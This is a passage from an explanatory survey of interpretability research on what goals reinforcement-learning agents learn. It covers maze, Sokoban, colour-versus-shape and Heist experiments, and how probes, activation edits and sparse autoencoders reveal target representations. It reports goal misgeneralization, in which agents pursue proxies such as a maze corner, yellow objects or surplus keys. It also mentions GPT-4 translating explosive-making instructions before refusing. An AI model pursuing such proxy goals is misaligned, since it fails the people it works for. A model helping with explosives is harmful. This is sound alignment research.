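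| Signal cheese far from the corner | Agent may still go to the corner | Agent goes to the signalled place | No clear prediction | Agent usually goes to the corner |

The location reading fits the evidence best. The last row counts most clearly against the "chosen destination" reading, because it shows that the channels can mark a place that the agent then ignores.

The layer's limited receptive field supports the same conclusion. At this depth, an activation at the cheese depends only on what is within about eight maze squares of it. But the agent's choice between cheese and corner depends on the walk from the decision square, which can be much farther away, so in large mazes these channels cannot yet contain the outcome of that choice.

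### Subtracting the cheese and hiding it

If subtracting the cheese vector only hides the cheese's location from the agent, the agent should behave exactly as it does in the same maze without cheese. Mini and colleagues tested this by placing the agent on every open square and drawing an arrow for its preferred move. In the mazes generated from seeds 0 and 12, the arrows were practically the same whether they subtracted the vector or removed the cheese, but in the maze from seed 7 they differed. The team concluded that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete account of what subtracting the vector does.

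Different action probabilities can produce the same arrow. Each arrow has a horizontal part, P(right) − P(left), and a vertical part, P(up) − P(down), so an agent that is certain to stay put and one that moves left or right with equal probability both get an arrow of length zero.

Maze 7 may be an exception because it is only five squares (about three activations) wide. The team computed the vector with the mouse on its starting square. In such a small maze, every activation that depends on the cheese also depends on the mouse, so the vector becomes inaccurate as soon as the mouse moves. This would produce a mismatch even if the channels held nothing like a goal.

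Another reader used the input image to explain why subtraction should often work. There, the vector is the cheese's pixels minus the pixels of an empty path, so subtracting it replaces the cheese with empty path. The reader expected the same result in later layers as long as the network was mostly decoding the image. The layer where subtraction stopped working would then be where the network begins to plan its moves.

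If this explanation is right, subtracting the vector should cancel the cheese more exactly in earlier layers, where each activation depends on a smaller part of the screen. But Turner recalls that the vector worked well in only one layer. Measuring how closely subtraction matches hiding the cheese at every layer, over many mazes, would show whether the prediction or Turner's recollection is right.

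Even a perfect match would not rule out that the agent had stopped seeking the cheese. An agent that still detected the cheese but no longer sought it would also go to the corner, because the cheese's location has no other use in this game. The failure to transfer to mazes with cheese elsewhere is better evidence against this explanation, since an agent that had stopped seeking cheese in general should ignore it wherever it is.

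### Looking for the wrong turn

The blog post about channel 121 was a final project for ARENA, a course in AI safety research. Its author wanted to find the part of the network that sends the mouse to the corner instead of to the cheese.

The comparison of mazes that differed in one wall picked out channel 121 and nine others in the last convolutional layer, and the author gave each a direction. Channels 121 and 71 seemed to mean "up", 73 "right", 112 "left" and 21 "down or left". Only the labels for 121 and 73 were checked on random mazes.

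Setting channel 121 to zero helped the agent find cheese in the bottom right corner more often than it hurt. In 15.7 percent of the mazes, only the edited agent found the cheese, and in 3.5 percent, only the original did. The test used mazes of 15 by 15 squares because the agent hardly ever reached cheese in that corner of the largest mazes.

The author concluded that the misgeneralization may be localizable to channels that point to the cheese in training mazes but often to the corner in other mazes. But a channel that only pushes the mouse up will seem to track the cheese unreliably whenever the agent heads up to the corner, even if the choice between cheese and corner happened in an earlier layer. The author recognized that the conclusion raises the question of why these channels respond to the path to the corner. One "wild guess" was that the agent first learned to go to the corner, then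 learned to seek cheese, and training stopped before the first habit disappeared.

The project and the work on the cheese-tracking channels together narrow down where the network computes whether the agent goes to the cheese. After eight convolutional layers, some channels track the cheese whether or not the agent goes to it. After fifteen, some channels track the agent's move whether or not it leads to the cheese. The network must therefore compute the choice in the seven layers between them or in the dense layers at the end, which combine the signals for moving in different directions.

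### Taking the weights apart

One obstacle to tracing that path is the step between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero. Which weights matter then depends on which activations happen to be positive. Oozeer and colleagues trained a maze agent without this step. In their bilinear layers, two filters examine the same patch of the input and the layer multiplies their results:

output = (u · x) × (v · x)

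Here x is the patch, written as a list of numbers, and u and v are the filters' weights. An output of this kind always splits into a weighted sum of squares,

output = λ₁ (f₁ · x)² + λ₂ (f₂ · x)² + …

where each f is a new filter, called an eigenfilter, and each λ gives its weight, which can be negative. If u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), for example, the output is x₁x₂, which equals

¼ (x₁ + x₂)² − ¼ (x₁ − x₂)²

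One eigenfilter responds to the sum of the two inputs and raises the output, while the other responds to their difference and lowers it. Researchers can find both from the weights alone.

To find the eigenfilters relevant to cheese, the researchers started from a linear probe that detected cheese on one particular square. They separated the probe's weights into combinations of channels and patterns of positions, then decomposed the preceding bilinear layer with respect to the most important combination of channels. The top positive eigenfilter responded most strongly to cheese but also to other things, and the top negative one suppressed those other responses without eliminating the response to cheese. Together they acted as a cheese detector, but that combination of channels accounted for only 30 percent of the variation in the probe's weights, and it took 16 combinations to account for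 90 percent.

The paper presents this as a way to test whether a probe has found something the agent uses, but its ablations do not test the cheese detector. The researchers kept only the strongest few eigenfilters for each output channel, regardless of what they responded to. When they removed the last convolutional layer's contribution entirely, the agent still solved the mazes but took more steps. When they kept two eigenfilters per channel, it performed as well as the unmodified agent.

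That recovery follows from the algebra, because a single product of two filters never needs more than two eigenfilters, so keeping two leaves the layer unchanged. The relevant test would be to remove only the two cheese eigenfilters and count how often the agent still finds the cheese.

Probes for the cheese's position scored at least 99.88 percent on the outputs of the residual blocks. Inside the blocks, before the layer's result is added to the input carried around it, none scored above 69.07 percent, barely more than the 67 percent for always answering "cheese". The residual connections may therefore carry most of the information about the position, with the convolutional layers adding little. However, one of the inner probes scored zero, so some of these low scores may reflect badly trained probes.

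Even a successful ablation would not settle the dispute over whether the channels encode a belief about the cheese's location or a goal. This agent had learned to find cheese, so a signal for the cheese's location and a signal for the agent's destination would nearly always match.

### A network with separate channels for objects and plans

Researchers have traced the steps from location to action much further in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines all 96 channels of the network's memory. Eight mainly mark where the targets, boxes or player are. Another 59, the path channels, hold the plan. Each of the basic path channels stands for one direction, and a high activation at a square means a box or the player will move that way from there.

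The filters that connect these channels build the plan step by step:

1. Filters that read the screen start short path segments next to boxes and targets.
2. "Plan extension kernels" lengthen the segments by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which the same kernels pass back along a segment to erase it.
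4. Where two segments compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested the labels by clearing what the channels had stored from the previous step. Clearing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, and clearing a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3 percent. Clearing the 37 channels outside this group lowered it by 10.5 percent. This last figure probably understates how much the network relies on the target locations, because the network can recompute them from the screen at every step.

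Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the player take a different action. Editing the box and player path channels together worked 88.1 percent of the time. For box movements alone, editing the channels worked slightly more often than using linear probes from earlier work (86.3 against 82.5 percent), and for player movements it worked much more often (53.2 against 20.7 percent). The researchers think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

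The Sokoban network stores an object's location and the agent's intended route in different channels, and researchers can identify the weights that turn one into the other. The maze network's cheese-tracking channels resemble the Sokoban network's object channels. Its channels 73 and 121 resemble a third group in the Sokoban network, which holds only the next move. Nobody has found a counterpart to the path channels in the maze network, and it may not have one, since it has no memory to build up a plan over several steps.

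Taufeeque and colleagues go further and compare the path activations to a value function, because they spread evidence for and against a route along its length and determine which alternative the agent takes. The match with the reward is imperfect, since the agent loses 0.1 points per step in training but the activations do not weaken on longer routes. The agent prefers short routes because their segments meet first. Even when a plan is well understood, part of what the agent pursues can therefore lie in the process that builds the plan rather than in any single channel.

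### A behavioural test for intention

Another approach is to define a goal by what would make the agent act differently, without looking at the channels. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that outcome guaranteed under the other action. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still have a reason if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it was a side effect.

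Applying the definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs and values, which are hard to read from a network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

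They apply the behavioural version to two CoinRun agents. The agent trained with the coin at the end keeps heading for the end when a coin is placed in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained with coins in varied places stops heading for the end and takes the coin, so it did intend to get it.

A coin directly in front of the agent is a poor test because touching the coin ends the level, so an agent that merely runs right may also collect it and stop. Coins off the agent's usual route better distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that doesn't, and the earlier experiments with moved coins support the same conclusions. The criterion also counts against "get to the end wall" as an intention, because when the character could pass through the wall, the agent kept moving right after reaching it.

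Ward and colleagues define intentions relative to circumstances, so an agent can intend to get the cheese in some mazes and not in others. In this respect, the criterion suits the maze agent with *n* = 5, which changes course for nearby cheese but ignores distant cheese.

We cannot tell whether channel 55 holds a goal or only a location from outcomes in the world and the behaviour of the whole agent. When an edit sends the mouse to an empty square, an observer could say that it still intends to get the cheese but is wrong about where the cheese is, or that it intends to reach the square, and would expect the same moves either way.

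Ward and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they tested the language model GPT-4. It translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the criterion implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The researchers offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, which would be a change of belief, or naming it may have made GPT-4 put more weight on avoiding harm, which would be a change of goal. The researchers note that the criterion works only if the observer and the agent have the same causal picture of the situation.

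A maze game in which the mouse sometimes has to avoid the cheese could show whether the channels hold a goal or only a location. The agent would need the cheese's location both to seek it and to avoid it. A channel that held the goal would respond differently in the two cases, unlike one that held only the location.

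## Colour, shape and what the agent detects in a target object

A maze agent might recognize the cheese by its colour, its shape or just a few of its pixels, and a label such as "get the cheese" does not specify which. Langosco and colleagues compared colour with shape in a second maze experiment. They replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line in a random place, trained an agent to reach it, and then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Both objects were placed randomly, so position favoured neither.

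The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. The researchers suggested the label "navigating to the yellow object". But choices between only two objects are little evidence that the agent goes to yellow things in general.

The test also had a technical flaw. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the result and found that shrinking the image to 64 by 64 pixels made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. An agent with no preference, which goes to whichever object it can see and otherwise picks at random, would choose the gem in about 65 percent of trials if the two disappear independently. The reported 89 percent is well above that, so the agent probably did favour the gem,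 but less strongly than the figure suggests.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler game. Its mazes are always 5 by 5 squares, which makes both objects clearly visible. The mazes have no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The objects have pure colours. Training an agent takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let the researchers train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

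### Yellow as red plus green

The first agent the researchers trained reached the yellow gem before the red line 81 percent of the time. This is about as strong as a preference can get in this game, because when they paired a yellow line with an invisible object, agents heading for the line still stepped on the invisible object first by accident in about 20 percent of episodes.

The researchers then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents also strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many of the same agents preferred a green line to the gem. An investigator who had tested the green line first might have concluded that these agents choose objects by shape.

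Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation depends on how the agent receives colour. Each input image consists of three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. These grids are called colour channels and are distinct from the channels inside the network. Yellow is (255, 255, 0), red is (255, 0, 0) and green is (0, 255, 0). A yellow line on a black background (0, 0, 0) therefore appears in both the red and green colour channels, and the agent can learn to find it through either one.

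Suppose an agent has learned to use only the green colour channel. In that channel, the yellow gem has a value of 255 and the red line has a value of 0, the same as the background. The agent goes to the gem because it cannot detect the red line, and it needs no concept of yellow or shape. The table gives the choices this explanation predicts on a black background.

| Colour channel the agent uses | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line | Red line or green line |
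|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Gem | Line if the agent detects shape, otherwise either | Green line |
| Red | Line if the agent detects shape, otherwise either | Gem | Red line |

In the green colour channel, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training. An agent that looks for lines in that channel will therefore seem to prefer shape when choosing between the gem and a green line, and colour when the line is red.

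The first 100 agents had trained on textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly distributed among the three colour channels. The researchers suspected this was why the red and green lines gave such different results. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more similar. When these agents chose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both colour channels.

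If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A linear regression across the 100 agents confirmed this relationship, with the first preference accounting for 56 percent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Measurement error can explain little of the rest, because each agent played 1,000 levels per test, which limits the standard error of its score to about 1.6 percentage points.

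Some agents clearly don't fit this pattern. Agent-8894 (the number is its random seed) prefers the green line to the red line, but prefers the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned to look for lines in either colour channel, with a weaker preference for green.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the target appeared only in the red colour channel. They expected all the agents to prefer a yellow line to a red gem, since yellow and red lines look the same in that channel. But the agents split about evenly, and the researchers had no explanation. The extra green in the yellow line may have led some agents to avoid it. In other tests, the same agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they took them for walls.

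### How much depends on the random seed

The random seed can change which object an agent prefers. A companion post, also called *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of two agents from the first 100 runs. Agent-3016 prefers the green line to the yellow gem and Agent-3472 prefers the gem, although both navigate competently and were trained in the same way.

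Langosco and colleagues reported that their result was consistent across several seeds. This is compatible with these findings, because most seeds produce agents that prefer the gem to a red line when the backgrounds are textured. Repeating a test with new seeds does not reveal differences between agents that respond the same way to the test's objects.

To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, which gives the agents more ways to find the target. The researchers then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Only one of the 512, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another agent performed worse than random movement when both lines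 were pure red, green or blue.

Image classifiers vary in a similar way. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) found that networks trained on photographs tend to group objects by shape rather than colour. The strength of this preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, even though they classified images about equally well. A feature found in one trained agent may therefore be missing or unimportant in another with the same training and score.

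### Scoring preferences among 24 objects

Jason Brown and Edward Young studied a much wider range of objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their 12 targets were crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings, each in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each target, then trained copies of each agent on a second target, with one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents for the main analysis.

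For testing, the researchers added green as a new colour, and circles and hollow diamonds as new shapes. This gave 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, if any.

They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rate players. Every object gets a score V, and the scores determine how often the agent should choose object A over object B:

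P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((V_B − V_A)/400))

An object that scores 200 points more than another should win 76 percent of the time. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 points above C, then A is 400 points above C and should beat it 91 percent of the time. Reaching neither object counts as a competitor with a score of zero, so the agent is more likely to reach neither object in an episode than to reach one with a negative score.

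Elo scores can describe an agent well only if its choices are consistent, because no set of scores fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To test for consistency, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing. This average covers all 298 agents in the study, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, and excludes pairs where the agent had hardly any preference.

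Training did not require the agent to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, so this result is informative. But it does not show that the network computes anything like a score, because an agent that goes to whichever object looks most like its training target would also rank objects consistently.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, based on the average score of all objects sharing each feature. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. Black is also the colour of the maze walls, so its low score could reflect trouble detecting black objects rather than a weaker preference for them.

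The agents prioritised shape over colour only on average. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

### Features that agents confuse

Training on one feature can also make an agent value a different one more or less, an effect that Brown and Young call feature confusion. To capture it, they fitted a model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training on a target also changes the value of similar features. If all values start at zero and training on a target runs to completion,

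value of another object / value of the target = s(other, target) / s(target, target)

where s adds up the fitted similarities between each feature of the first object and each feature of the second. Take an agent that has trained on a red cross, and compare the red cross with itself. The similarities are 4.52 for red with red, 8.88 for cross with cross and −0.41 for red with cross, which counts twice, so the total is 12.58. For a blue cross, the total is 8.88 − 0.41 − 0.12 − 0.48 = 7.87, so it gets about 63 percent of the target's value. A red diamond gets only 29 percent. This is how the model expresses the finding that agents trained on crosses generalize mainly by shape.

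The strongest positive confusion in the fitted model is between diamonds and circles, with a similarity of 1.28. Training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, even though no agent was trained to reach a circle. Both are solid shapes drawn in a 16-by-16 square, so the network may not distinguish them well. "Go to the diamond" may therefore be the wrong label for an agent that responds to any compact, solid shape. Crosses and rings have a similarity of −1.46, so training on one makes the other less attractive.

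### What remains from earlier training

Brown and Young found that agents trained on two targets in turn kept their preferences from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and had also learned to favour crosses. The same pattern appeared across the agents with two training stages, whether or not their two targets shared a feature.

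This is probably because the second stage does little to undo the first preference. The old target never appears in that stage, so the agent never loses reward by going to it.

When the two targets share a feature, training on the first can also hinder learning about the second. An agent trained on another red object and then on a red cross came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, and its preference for red grew stronger instead. An agent that already goes to red objects will reach many of the red crosses from the start, which leaves less for the second stage of training to correct. In the model, an agent trained on a red diamond gives a red cross 42 percent of its target's value before it has been rewarded for one.

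Reversing the order of two targets that share a feature can therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. Across all the agents, though, order matters less than the set of targets. A version of the model that ignores training order predicts almost as well as the full one. A version that considers only the last target does much worse, so an investigator who knows only an agent's latest task could easily mislabel it.

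### Why the studies disagree about shape

Colour seemed to decide the agent's choice in the 2022 work, while shape usually decided it in the 2026 work. The three studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a maze square in pixels | 2 to 3 | About 13 | 16 |
| Training target | Yellow line | Mostly a yellow or white line | One or two of 12 objects |
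| Test | Yellow gem or red line | Lines and gems in various colours | 276 pairs |
| Feature that seemed to matter most | Colour | Depends on the test colours and the seed | Usually shape |

In the 2022 mazes, objects still visible after the image was shrunk were only one to four coloured pixels. The agent could hardly make out shapes, so unsurprisingly colour mattered more. But the objects' small size cannot fully explain this, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first 100 agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, even though they could see both shapes clearly.

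The choice of colours probably contributed too. Yellow shares one colour channel with red and another with green, which is why swapping the red line for a green one changed the results so much. Brown and Young used red, green and blue, which share no channel. Their floors must be lighter than black, since black objects are visible on them. On a white floor, red and blue objects both appear dark in the green channel, so an agent relying on that channel could recognize a cross but could not tell a red cross from a blue one. This would favour shape over colour, although nobody has tested whether it explains the result.

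Studies of image classifiers disagree in much the same way. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the right answer equally well. All three network types they tested relied overwhelmingly on colour, whereas the networks that Ritter and colleagues had trained on photographs favoured shape. Which feature is simplest depends on the images, and Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks tend to find simple features first because far more weight settings produce solutions that use them.

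Forcing a network to choose between two features also has drawbacks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much performance dropped. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape in ordinary photographs, but networks for medical images depend more on colour. A similar maze test would show the agent a single object without its usual colour, or without its usual shape, and count how often the agent still reaches it.

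### What a test inside the network would add

The colour-channel explanation and the feature scores are hypotheses about what the network detects, supported only by behavioural evidence. An agent that chooses a yellow gem over a red line may not have detected the line, or it may have detected it and gone to the gem anyway. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that runs past a coin may or may not have detected it.

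Erasing the target from one colour channel at a time would directly measure how much each agent relies on red and on green. In their regression, Ramanauskas and Şimşek had to infer this reliance from the agent's choice between two lines. If the direct measure explained much more than 56 percent of the variation in the choice of the gem, the explanation would be considerably stronger.

Researchers could then look for channels that track the location of the yellow line, as Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese. They could then show the agent a red line. If these channels do not respond, the agent probably does not recognize the red line as a target. If they respond as strongly as they do to the gem, the preference must arise in later layers or elsewhere in the network. Raising the same channels' activations at an empty square would test whether they influence where the agent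 goes.

For the agents with two training stages, a similar test could show whether the second stage adds a new detector beside the old one or changes the old one to respond to both targets. Elo scores cannot distinguish the two, because both could produce the same choices. Researchers would need to repeat such tests on agents with opposite preferences, such as Agent-3016 and Agent-3472, before generalising about what this kind of training produces.

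## How a maze agent with several targets encodes the current one

Heist, another of the Procgen games, gives an agent several targets in one episode. The agent has to steal a gem from a maze, but blue, green and red locks block the way, and each opens only with a key of the same colour. Unlike an agent trained only to find cheese, an agent that plays Heist well must head for different objects at different times, so some part of its network has to select the next target.

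Heist shows the keys the player holds in the top right corner of the screen, so even an agent without memory can tell from a single image which keys it has. The gem is also harder to reach by accident than the cheese. Cobbe and colleagues, who designed Heist, trained agents without letting them see the screen, and these agents averaged 4 out of a possible 10 points in Maze but only 2 out of 10 in Heist.

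### An agent that collected keys it did not need

Langosco and colleagues had earlier adapted Heist into a game called Keys and Chests, following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. Any key opens any chest, opening a chest uses up the key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The number of chests an agent can open is therefore limited by

chests opened ≤ min( keys collected, chests visited )

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, every key can open a chest, and an agent that concentrates on keys will run into enough chests along the way. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all 10 before it opened the last chest.

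They labelled its goal "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests", but "collect all the keys, then open the chests" would fit most of the same behaviour. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a 50-step detour lowers the value of the last chest by only about 5 percent, so the agent's habit of taking detours is weak evidence that it prefers keys to chests.

After collecting keys, the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the ones displayed in its inventory, leaving chests unopened and missing the reward for them. This suggests that the network responded to the image of a key without properly distinguishing keys in the maze from keys the agent already had. Langosco and colleagues did not examine the network's internals to check this.

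### The same channels for all four objects

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the write-up of a thesis project at the University of Cape Town, examines the internals of a Heist agent. The agent's network has five convolutional layers, the same number as the 2020 CoinRun network, and trained for about 800 million steps, four times the usual amount for Procgen.

The study found that the same channels respond to all three keys and the gem, but with different strengths for different objects. No object has a separate channel of its own. The responses to different objects had a correlation of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in another.

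These figures are compatible with a code based on response strength, because correlation ignores overall strength. Suppose four channels respond to one object with (8, 4, 2, 0) and to another with (4, 2, 1, 0). The correlation is 1, even though the nonzero responses to the first object are twice as large. A later layer could tell the two objects apart by the size of the response alone.

The real correlations are a little below 1. Squaring them gives 0.91 and 0.87, so the channels' responses to one object account for roughly nine tenths of the variation in their responses to another. The rest may be noise, but it could also be a small pattern specific to each object, which a trained network can use well. The objects therefore share most of their code, but they may differ in more than strength.

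A high correlation might also arise because some channels respond to any small coloured object on a path, whether or not the agent has a reason to go there. The channels' responses to the player's own character would be a useful comparison, since the character is never a target.

### Changing the target with one number

If the network distinguishes objects by activation strength, then changing the strength everywhere should change the agent's choice. The study tested this by adding the same constant to every activation in a layer. Before the change, the agent chose the blue key first in 93 percent of cases. With a constant of +4.8, it chose the green key first in 94 percent of cases.

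The edit contains no information about where the green key is, so the network still has to find the key and navigate to it, which it evidently can. In the maze experiments of Mini and colleagues, by contrast, the person making the edit had to pick a place and raise an activation there.

Because the constant affects which place the agent chooses, the later layers must respond to the absolute level of activity, with thresholds or something like them. If they only scored each place by a weighted sum of its activations, and the agent went to the place with the highest score, the constant would raise all the scores equally and the choice would not change.

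The arithmetic of a convolutional layer makes this more concrete. Each filter in the next layer adds up its inputs, multiplied by its weights, and then adds a fixed number called the bias. Adding a constant c to all the inputs changes the filter's output by

c × (sum of the filter's weights)

at every position except near the edges of the image. If no other step comes between, the edit is the same as changing the biases. With c = 4.8, a filter whose weights add up to 0.5 gives an output 2.4 higher everywhere, and one whose weights add up to zero is unaffected. So the edit shifts the levels at which later filters begin to respond, some more than others.

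A made-up example shows how that could swap one key for another. Suppose the agent goes to whichever object produces a level closest to −2, and that the blue key produces −2 and the green key −6.8. Adding 4.8 turns these into +2.8 and −2. The green key now produces the level that the blue key did before, so the agent goes to the green key instead.

If this kind of account is right, other constants should make the agent choose the red key and the gem, and its choice should move from one object to the next as the constant grows. A switch between only two objects would be weaker evidence, because a large disturbance might just disable whatever usually favours the blue key and leave the green key as the agent's next preference.

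The strength of this evidence also depends on the size of the edit. Most of the study's edits needed values far outside the range the network normally produces, as the write-up acknowledges. The agent still reached one particular key 94 percent of the time, which is evidence that the edit acted on something the network uses. But a component that moves the agent at +4.8 may not be the one the network uses to switch from one key to the next.

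### Regions still to visit

The study proposes a mechanism for that change from one object to the next. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An object that the agent has not yet collected produces negative activity in the part of the layer that corresponds to its place in the maze.
2. Later layers treat a region with negative activity as somewhere the agent still has to go.
3. When the agent collects the object, the activity there rises towards zero, and the region stops attracting the agent.
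4. The regions that are still negative now determine where the agent goes.

These activations can be thought of as a map of where the agent still has to go. To test this, the study clamped a region's activations to zero at every step. The agent then avoided that region, whatever object was there.

The same kind of edit removes the attraction of any of the objects, as expected from their shared channels. If a blue key and a gem depended on separate features, one would expect an edit to affect them differently.

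The clamp result has a simpler reading, though. Setting all the activity in a region to zero erases whatever the layer contained about that region, including the presence of any object. An agent that cannot detect a key will not go to it, under almost any theory of how the network chooses targets. The cheese vector had the same problem, since subtracting it mostly had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

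One further test would be to clamp a region that the agent must cross to reach another object. If zero means "nothing left to do here", the agent should still cross the region, but if it treats the region as a wall or a danger, it should avoid it. Another test would be to make the activity negative in an empty region. This should attract the agent, much as the edits in the cheese maze drew the mouse to places without cheese, and hiding an object could not explain that attraction.

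The mechanism also requires the weights to act on the negative values before the ReLU sets them to zero, because afterward a region at −3 and a region at 0 have the same value.

### Reading the target from each layer

The study also used linear probes, trained on each layer, to predict the agent's target and direction of movement. The accuracy of such probes is easy to over-interpret when the agent has strong habits. If it goes to the blue key first 93 percent of the time, a probe that always outputs "blue key", whatever the activations, will be right about 93 percent of first choices. The inventory in the corner of the screen makes later targets much easier to predict, because a key the agent already holds cannot be its next target.

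*Searching for Goals*, a project page about an agent that plays Craftax, ran into this problem. Craftax, like Crafter, is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with about 5 million parameters. Linear probes predicted with high accuracy which of several goals it was pursuing. But probes that received only the agent's raw observation did just as well, since what the player sees and carries often makes the next step clear. Using the first probes' directions as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

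Editing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent a little further on a single new reward, such as one for killing cows, while penalizing changes to the weights. Copying the most-changed weights back into the original agent gave it the new behaviour. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights, or at most 1 percent, were enough to match the retrained copy.

This does not prove that those weights encoded the goal before the extra training, which may have built something new, and the penalty encouraged it to do so with few changes. The author calls the results inconclusive and suspects that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals rather than a general goal setting that could be switched to any target. Adding a constant to a layer, as in the successful Heist edit, amounts to changing biases, which are also network parameters. That edit may therefore be more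 like these weight edits than like inserting the idea of a green key.

Language models show a similar gap between reading a goal from activations and steering behavior by editing them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to recover a rough map of a grid world, including the goal square, from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B. In a preliminary test, the researchers replaced one layer's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved, but this had no useful effect. They cite other work suggesting that a single layer may be enough for a probe, while an effective edit has to be spread more widely. In the Heist agent, editing one layer was enough to change the choice, but the edit was much cruder and larger.

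A maze experiment with two objects comes closer to Heist. *High level interpretability* took an agent trained to find cheese, placed a cheese and a red gem in its mazes, and trained probes to read each object's position throughout the network. The paper predicted that the middle and later layers would carry the cheese's position but not the gem's, and the results matched. The gem's position was about as easy to read as in a network with random weights.

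That comparison with an untrained network matters because probes did better than chance even there. Residual connections carry much of the image forward whether or not the network has learned to use it. The gem was already harder to detect than the cheese in the input image, so part of the difference may come from how the objects look. The researchers also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the cheese from one that avoids it, and that it fails for the corner because every network they tried encoded the top right.

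### What sparse autoencoders found

The Heist network may still have a blue key feature spread over many channels. A common tool for finding such features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a list of features while using only a few of them at a time. If blue keys and green keys produce different patterns across the channels, having a separate feature for each should help the autoencoder rebuild the activations.

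Sparse autoencoders did not yield one feature per object in the Heist agent. The shared code would produce this result, so it is better evidence than most failed searches, which may only reflect poor settings. Suppose all four objects produce the same pattern (2, 1, 0) across three channels, multiplied by 4 for one object and by 3, 2 and 1 for the others. A single feature that takes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 is enough to rebuild these activations. Separate features would take up more of the autoencoder's feature list without improving the reconstruction.

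The example also shows why a simple detector can miss an object that the network distinguishes. A single threshold on that one feature can pick out the object with the value 4 or the one with the value 1, but not the one with the value 3, because any threshold that includes the 3 also includes either the 4 or the 1. Picking out that object requires a range with both a lower and an upper limit.

Sparse autoencoders were also of little help in the Sokoban network, but for a different reason. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that every interpretable feature the autoencoders found was already present in a single channel. For action features, the autoencoders' versions scored 5.9 percent lower on F1 than the channels did. The autoencoders had no overlapping features to separate there. In Heist, the encodings of the objects do overlap, but a list of separate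 features is poorly suited to describing that overlap.

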